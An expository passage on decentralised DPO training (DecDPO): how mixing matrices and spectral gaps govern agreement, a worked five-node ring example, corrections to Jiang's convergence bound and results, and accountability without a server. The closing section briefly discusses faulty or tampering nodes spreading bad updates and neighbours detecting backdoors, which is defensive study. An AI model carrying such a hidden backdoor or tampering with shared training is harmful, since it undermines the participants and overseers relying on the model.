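Some decentralised projects distribute the computing but not the data. *INTELLECT-2* (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, 2025) describes training a 32-billion-parameter model with reinforcement learning, using computers contributed by volunteers around the world. The volunteers' machines generated answers to public maths and coding tasks, and programs marked the answers right or wrong. The project used no human preferences, so it had no preference data to keep private. A trusted central cluster did all the training and sent out new weights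 through relay servers.

The volunteers' machines did about 4.5 times as much computation as the central cluster, so the arrangement can save a developer a lot of hardware. But the same company used a single cluster of 512 GPUs for a later model, INTELLECT-3, according to inference shell's *Intellect 3*.

### One round of DecDPO

DecDPO, the serverless method in Jiang's paper, keeps the comparisons on separate network nodes, each with its own copy of the policy. Each round has three steps.

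1. The node draws a small batch of its comparisons and computes the DPO gradient at its current parameters.
2. It receives its neighbours' parameters and takes a weighted average of those and its own.
3. It multiplies the gradient by the step size and subtracts the result from that average.

For node $i$ in round $r$, this gives

$$\theta_i^{r+1}=\sum_j W_{ij}\,\theta_j^r-\eta\,g_i(\theta_i^r)$$

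where $W_{ij}$ is the weight that node $i$ gives to node $j$. The gradient uses the parameters from before the averaging, so a node can compute it while its neighbours' parameters are still arriving.

The weights form a symmetric mixing matrix. Its rows and columns each add up to one, and the weight between two nodes that aren't neighbours is zero. *LoDAdaC* (2026) explains that these conditions ensure mixing preserves the average over the whole network. If every node is connected to every other and all the weights are equal, one mixing step gives every node the same average. *DICE* (2025) points out that FedAvg corresponds to this special case.

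Suppose five nodes form a ring, and each gives a weight of 0.5 to its own value and 0.25 to each neighbour's. One mixing step for a single parameter looks like this:

| Node | Before | Calculation | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 0.5 × 6 + 0.25 × (7 + 2) | 5.25 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.5 × 2 + 0.25 × (6 + 1) | 2.75 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × (2 + 4) | 2.00 |
| 4 | 4 | 0.5 × 4 + 0.25 × (1 + 7) | 4.00 |
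| 5 | 7 | 0.5 × 7 + 0.25 × (4 + 6) | 6.00 |

The mean stays at 4, while the average squared distance from it falls from 5.2 to 2.2. Each node then takes its own gradient step. If node 1's gradient times the step size is 0.1, it finishes the round at 5.15.

These rules also affect how much each participant's preferences count. FedAvg usually weights clients by how much data they have, but DecDPO weights every node equally. A clinic with 50 comparisons has as much influence as a hospital with 50,000, unless the participants agree to scale their gradients by dataset size.

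### How quickly the nodes agree

The speed of mixing depends on ρ, the second-largest eigenvalue of the mixing matrix in absolute value. Each mixing step shrinks the nodes' overall distance from their mean to at most ρ times its previous value. For the ring above, ρ is 0.65, so each step cuts the squared distance to at most 43% of what it was, almost exactly as in the table.

*Improved Analysis of the Accelerated Noisy Power Method* (2026) defines the spectral gap as 1 − ρ, and a larger gap means faster agreement. The ring's gap is 0.35, but Jiang and colleagues' position paper, which uses the same ring and weights, gives it as 0.5. Reducing any disagreement to less than 1% of its original size takes 11 mixing steps with the correct gap, rather than the seven it would take with a gap of 0.5.

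Large rings are much slower. With 100 nodes and the same weights, ρ is 0.999, and the same reduction could take about 4,700 steps. A complete network, in which every node is connected to every other, needs only one step. But each node would have to send its parameters to 99 others, which is nearly 16 GB per round for a 160 MB adapter, compared with 320 MB on the ring.

A complete network also offers the least privacy. Every node sees everyone's parameters before and after each round, so it can compute the averages and recover each node's gradient exactly. On a ring, a node's two neighbours could recover its gradient by working together. Nodes would therefore need added noise or secure aggregation even if they trusted the network's design.

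### The convergence bound

Jiang bounds the same quantity as for federated DPO, the average squared gradient of the overall loss, but now at the mean of the nodes' parameters:

$$G\le\frac{2\Delta_0}{\eta R}+\frac{32L^2\eta^2\zeta^2}{1-\rho^2}+\frac{16L^2\eta^2\kappa^2}{1-\rho^2}$$

The symbols mean the same as in the FedDPO bound, and the step size can be at most $\sqrt{1-\rho^2}/(4L)$. The first term shrinks with more training. The other two come from sampling noise and from differences between the nodes' data, and both grow as the network becomes less connected.

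With the earlier example's values ($L=10$, $\eta=0.001$, noise variance 4, heterogeneity 1 and an initial gap of 0.5), the first term is 0.100 after 10,000 rounds. The two network terms together add 0.014 for a complete network of five nodes, 0.025 for the ring above and 0.060 for a path (a ring with one link missing). For the ring of 100 nodes, they add 7.3, so the bound guarantees almost nothing at this step size.

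If the step size shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{R}$, the network terms eventually become negligible. Jiang concludes that removing the server carries no penalty in the long run. That may be true, but a badly connected network could need far more rounds than anyone would run before those terms become negligible.

The bound also leaves out the noise in the average of the nodes' gradients, which would remain even if the nodes always agreed. The FedDPO bound has a term for this noise, $2L\eta\zeta^2/N$. The same term would add 0.016 here, more than the two network terms for a complete network. It wouldn't change the long-run rate, because it shrinks as fast as the first term.

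A more serious problem is that Jiang's proof drops a factor of 2 when bounding how the nodes' disagreement changes from one round to the next. With the factor restored, the calculation guarantees agreement only if ρ is below about 0.71, so the guarantee does not cover the path.

A more careful calculation would still show that the nodes stay close together, but with a larger penalty for lasting differences between their data. Suppose a node's data move it a distance $d$ away from the mean in every round, while mixing keeps a share $\rho$ of its existing distance. The distance settles at $d/(1-\rho)$, so the squared error grows with $1/(1-\rho)^2$ rather than $1/(1-\rho^2)$. For the path, these equal 62 and 4.2 respectively. Clients whose preferences differ therefore need a well-connected network more than the theorem suggests.

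### Four networks of five nodes

Jiang tested DecDPO on four networks, using the same small model and datasets as for FedDPO. The table shows the consensus error, the average squared distance between the nodes' parameters and their mean. The star network has one hub connected to four outer nodes.

| Network | ρ | Predicted error, relative to the complete network | Measured, SHP | Measured, HH-RLHF |
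|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 0 | 1.0 | about 0 | 0.04 |
| Ring | 0.54 | 1.4 | 0.04 | 0.18 |
| Star | 0.80 (Jiang gives 0.45) | 2.8 | 0.40 | 1.72 |
| Path | 0.87 | 4.2 | 0.35 | 1.00 |

The complete network, ring and path come in the order the theorem predicts, but they don't follow the theoretical curve as closely as Jiang says. The theorem predicts about three times as much error for the path as for the ring, while the measured ratio was nearly nine on SHP and between five and six on HH-RLHF. The larger penalty, $1/(1-\rho)^2$, would predict a ratio of 13, so the measurements lie between the two predictions.

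The star did much worse than Jiang expected. He attributes this to its small size and lopsided shape, but his value for ρ is probably wrong. The Metropolis–Hastings rule, a standard way of choosing weights mentioned in *Communication-Efficient Decentralized Optimization via Double-Communication Symmetric ADMM* (2025), reproduces his ρ for the ring and the path but gives 0.80 for the star. No weights that satisfy the theorem's conditions can bring ρ below 0.75 for a five-node star.

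With the corrected value, the star should have about two thirds of the path's error. Its error was slightly higher than the path's on SHP and 1.7 times the path's on HH-RLHF, so the correction explains much of the anomaly but not all of it. Jiang also expects the effect to diminish in larger networks, but a larger star should mix more slowly because the hub divides its weight among more nodes. FedAvg's server is also a hub, but FedAvg avoids this problem because each client replaces its parameters with the server's average instead of moving only part of the way towards the hub.

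DecDPO on a ring reached a lower gradient than FedDPO on both datasets, which Jiang attributes to extra computation. DecDPO's nodes took five local steps per round and FedDPO's clients took three, or 400 steps against 240 over 80 rounds. When FedDPO's clients took six steps per round, they reached a gradient of 0.16 on HH-RLHF, slightly lower than DecDPO's 0.2 or so, so there is no evidence that removing the server improved training. Jiang also acknowledges that the theorem covers only one local step per round.

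### Resetting the reference without a server

DPO nodes also need a common reference policy, and without a server there is no central source to distribute one during training. Jiang and colleagues propose "neighbourhood consensus", in which each node periodically replaces its reference with the weighted average of its own and its neighbours' current policies. On the five-node ring, they compared resetting the references this way every four rounds with keeping each node's initial reference.

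Resetting the references appeared to do much worse, with a final loss between 0.68 and 0.70, compared with 0.55 for fixed references. Jiang and colleagues suggest that the references kept changing before the nodes could use them, and that resetting less often might help.

This could be a problem. In the ring example above, the nodes' averages after one mixing step ranged from 2 to 6. If those averages became the new references, every node would have a different one, so the resets would introduce the mismatch they were meant to remove. Fixed references can't diverge during training, and they are identical throughout if all the nodes start from the same model.

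As in the federated version, each reset returns the loss to about 0.69 whatever the policy has learned, while a fixed reference lets it keep falling, so the losses don't show that resetting made the policy worse. When Jiang and colleagues compared both policies with the initial model, without privacy noise, the two policies had similar success on held-out comparisons. The resets alone may not explain the higher loss on the ring, because the federated version also used resets and its loss fell to 0.62.

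The paper also reports that the nodes' parameters stayed slightly further apart with resets, at 0.13 to 0.14, than without them, at about 0.13. That difference is too small to support much of an explanation.

As in a federation, the simplest solution is to keep the shared starting model as the reference. If the nodes need a newer one, they could average their candidate references repeatedly before adopting them. On this ring, 11 exchanges would remove at least 99% of the disagreement, but doing that every four rounds would nearly quadruple the communication.

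### Who answers for the model?

A server's operator can check the shared model, exclude a client and keep records. Without a server, there may not be a single model to check, because each node has its own version. DecDPO's theorem describes the mean of all the versions, which may not match any node's version. A safety test of one hospital's model is therefore weak evidence about another's until the two have nearly converged.

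Removing a faulty node is also harder. On the five-node ring, a bad update reaches every other node within two rounds, so cutting off its source doesn't undo the damage. The remaining nodes would have to go back to model versions from before the update. They would also form a path of four, which, with the same weights between neighbours, has a spectral gap of only 0.15. Losing either inner node would then split the network.

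Neighbours can look for signs of tampering themselves. *Your Neighbors Know* (2026) studies this approach for backdoors, which are hidden behaviours triggered by certain inputs. But a node that wrongly rejects an honest neighbour changes the mixing matrix and may slow agreement. INTELLECT-2's central validators have an easier problem because they can repeat part of a volunteer's computation on public tasks, which they could not do with a doctor's private judgement. They can then expel anyone who cheated.

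Jiang and colleagues also raise the legal problem that the EU AI Act requires an identifiable deployer, which a network of anonymous nodes may not have. Under the Act, a deployer is an organisation that uses an AI system in its work, so a hospital using its own node's model would be easy to identify. The provider, who develops the system and puts it into service under their own name, is harder to identify. If each hospital counts as the provider of its own version, it may have to answer for training data it isn't allowed to see.

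Three remedies have been suggested. The participants could be known institutions bound by data-sharing agreements, rather than anonymous. Cryptographic proofs and logs that nobody can alter could show where an update came from. A small group of auditing nodes could oversee the network.

The agreements would do the most to settle legal responsibility, and hospitals already sign similar ones for research. Logs would help the nodes decide how far to roll back the model after a bad update. A cryptographic proof could show that a node followed the agreed procedure, but not that its users chose their preferred answers honestly. The auditing nodes would need the power to suspend training and exclude members, which would give them much of a server's role. Jiang and colleagues accept this compromise and describe accountable, nearly decentralised systems as the practical target. They leave open what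 recourse a community would have if the model harmed it.
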